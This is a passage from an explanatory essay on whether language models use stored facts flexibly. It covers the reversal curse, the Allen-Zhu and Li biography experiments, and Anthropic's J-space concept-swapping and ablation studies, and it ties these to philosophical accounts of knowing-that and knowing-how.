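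The training objective also matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns partly by filling in blanks, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. Storing facts in a transformer's weights therefore does not inevitably produce the one-way behaviour. But these improvements do not necessarily show that the models reason from their stored facts, because training on reversed text may simply store the second direction too.

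### Facts that a model has stored but cannot use

A model may also store a fact in a form that only helps it recite a text. Allen-Zhu and Li studied this in 2023 with biographies of invented people. They taught models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When the training data contained only one version of each biography, the models could recite them but answered hardly any of the test questions correctly, even after more training on questions. When the data contained several versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order, the models answered most of the test questions correctly.

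Classifiers helped explain the difference. When a model had trained on varied versions of each biography, a simple classifier could read a person's details from the residual stream at the person's name. When the model had trained on only one version, many details became readable only later in the biography, after the text that preceded them. The name was then not enough to retrieve those details without the preceding sentences, much as some people can remember a line of a song only by singing the lines before it.

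This result is good evidence that the distinction between reciting and knowing a fact can correspond to a difference inside a network. In both cases, the information was the same and the models could reproduce the training text. But both kinds of storage could be in the same MLP layers, so the result doesn't support a division between modules.

In another study that year, Allen-Zhu and Li tested what models could do with facts they could retrieve. Models that could state someone's birth month did poorly when asked whether the month was even-numbered, or whether one person was born earlier in the year than another, unless they wrote out the relevant facts first, both in training and when answering. When asked to identify a person from their details, they scored almost zero.

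In these tests, a model could draw only limited inferences from a fact in its weights until it wrote the fact out. Once the fact is in the text, attention can pass it to any procedure that uses it. But the models were small and trained mostly on artificial biographies, so larger models trained on varied text might use their facts more flexibly without writing them out.

### Swapping France for China

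The most detailed evidence for flexible use comes from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for information that Claude models could put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every token in the vocabulary, they found a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. They did this by measuring how small changes at a layer affect the last layer, and averaging over a thousand prompts:

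J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the stream at token position t in the layer under study, and h_final(t′) is the stream after the last layer at the same or a later position. Multiplying J by the unembedding gives one vector per token. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. Without J, it would be the logit lens.

Only about 25 of these vectors are usually active at once. The J-space is the set of patterns that a small number of them can form together. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

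To replace one concept with another, the researchers exchanged the amounts of two vectors in the stream:

c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the vectors for "France" and "China", V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, c is the amount of each in the stream, and σ swaps the two amounts. If the vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and the stream contains 4 units of "France", 0.5 of "China" and 7 of something else, it will contain 0.5 units of "France", 4 of "China" and 7 of the other thing afterwards. Everything unrelated to the two vectors stays the same.

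Gurnee and colleagues made this swap in the middle layers while the model answered four questions about France. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. The model evidently uses one representation of the country for all four.

The swap was less reliable in a larger test, which covered countries, months, animals and number words. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, so the model may represent some concepts in a form that the lens does not capture.

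This is evidence that the model meets something like Evans's generality constraint, since one concept can combine with many relations. It is weaker evidence that the model passes Stich's test, because the four answers depend on four different facts about China. Those facts could be in separate weights, and each might have only one use.

### Using one fact to reach another

A two-step question tests Stich's idea more directly, because the model has to use a stored fact as a premise. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to recall that spiders spin webs and then how many legs a spider has. The word "spider" appeared in the J-space, though not in the prompt or the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku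 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers than swapping the answers, so the model seems to use the concept before it has found the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the vector for "spider" already contains some of the answer "8", which would make the result less interesting.

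In a further test on 90 questions, the researchers derived a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the new concept from entering the J-space in later layers.

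They also showed the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". Asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its word for "hello" became "Bonjour", and the currency before the euro became the franc. Here, one piece of information served several inferences, though the model got it from the prompt, not its weights. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

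Another experiment comes even closer to Stich's distinction, because it suggests that the same information can serve a single skill in one context and be available for inference in another. A model has to track line length to continue a text with lines of a fixed width. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties had no effect on where it broke the line. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and the same change turned its answer from 46 to 65. The model could also use the count for an unusual purpose, such as giving the first letter of the number.

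### What remains without the J-space

If flexible use depends on the J-space, removing its contents should impair reasoning more than routine abilities. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space vectors at each token position from a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the tokens the model was most likely to output next, to avoid deleting its answer.

With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model judged whether a sentence was grammatical, classified its sentiment and found answers in a passage about as well as before, and it did almost as well on MMLU. Its scores on translation, summaries and completing analogies fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its scores on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models use facts more easily after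 stating them.

Removing the J-space hurt factual recall more on one benchmark than on another. Gurnee and colleagues describe one-step recall as automatic, and the MMLU results support this, but accuracy on TriviaQA fell below Haiku's level. Part of the reason may again be that MMLU is multiple-choice. Trivia questions also often describe their subject indirectly, and a model may need the J-space to work out who or what they are about. Whatever the reason, removing the J-space separated routine uses of information from uses that combine it in a new way, rather than facts from procedures, and recalling a fact can be either kind of use.

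The J-space also consists of directions in the same units that carry the model's other information, so it isn't a separate place in the network, as Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The two neuroscientists helped develop the theory that inspired the study. MLP layers amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and a small group of attention heads carries them from one token position to another. Both kinds of module therefore contribute to flexible use. Gurnee and colleagues don't yet know what makes a piece of information enter the J-space. Anthropic studied its own models, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

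### Two philosophical accounts of what models know

The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul propose that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities. They contrast it with people's "worldly" knowledge, which depends on structured models of how the world is. A language model could acquire some worldly knowledge if building such a world model helps with its tasks enough to be worth the resources. Their account starts close to Ryle's, since it describes what a language model knows by what it can do. However, it allows a language model to have more than a collection of abilities, and it treats the difference between the two kinds of knowledge as a matter of degree.

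*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes three levels of understanding by how a model organises information. Conceptual understanding requires a feature that links different appearances of the same thing, such as the many ways a text can refer to France. Understanding the state of the world requires connections between features that match the facts, such as a link between France and Paris, and the ability to keep track of changes. Principled understanding requires a compact circuit that connects many facts, so the model no longer has to rely on memorising each one.

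These levels do not exactly match knowing-that and knowing-how. The second is the closest to knowing facts, but the third is also a way of understanding facts, through a procedure for producing them. In this sense, a model that has learned to add has a better understanding of why 36 and 59 make 95 than one that has memorised the sum.

Beckmann and Queloz also stress that models, unlike people, use several dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has two routes from Dallas to Austin. One goes through Texas, using one fact to reach another, while the other is a shortcut closer to a fixed response. If both contribute to the same answer, the model can have flexible knowledge and a narrow habit at the same time, and it may be a mistake to ask which it "really" has.
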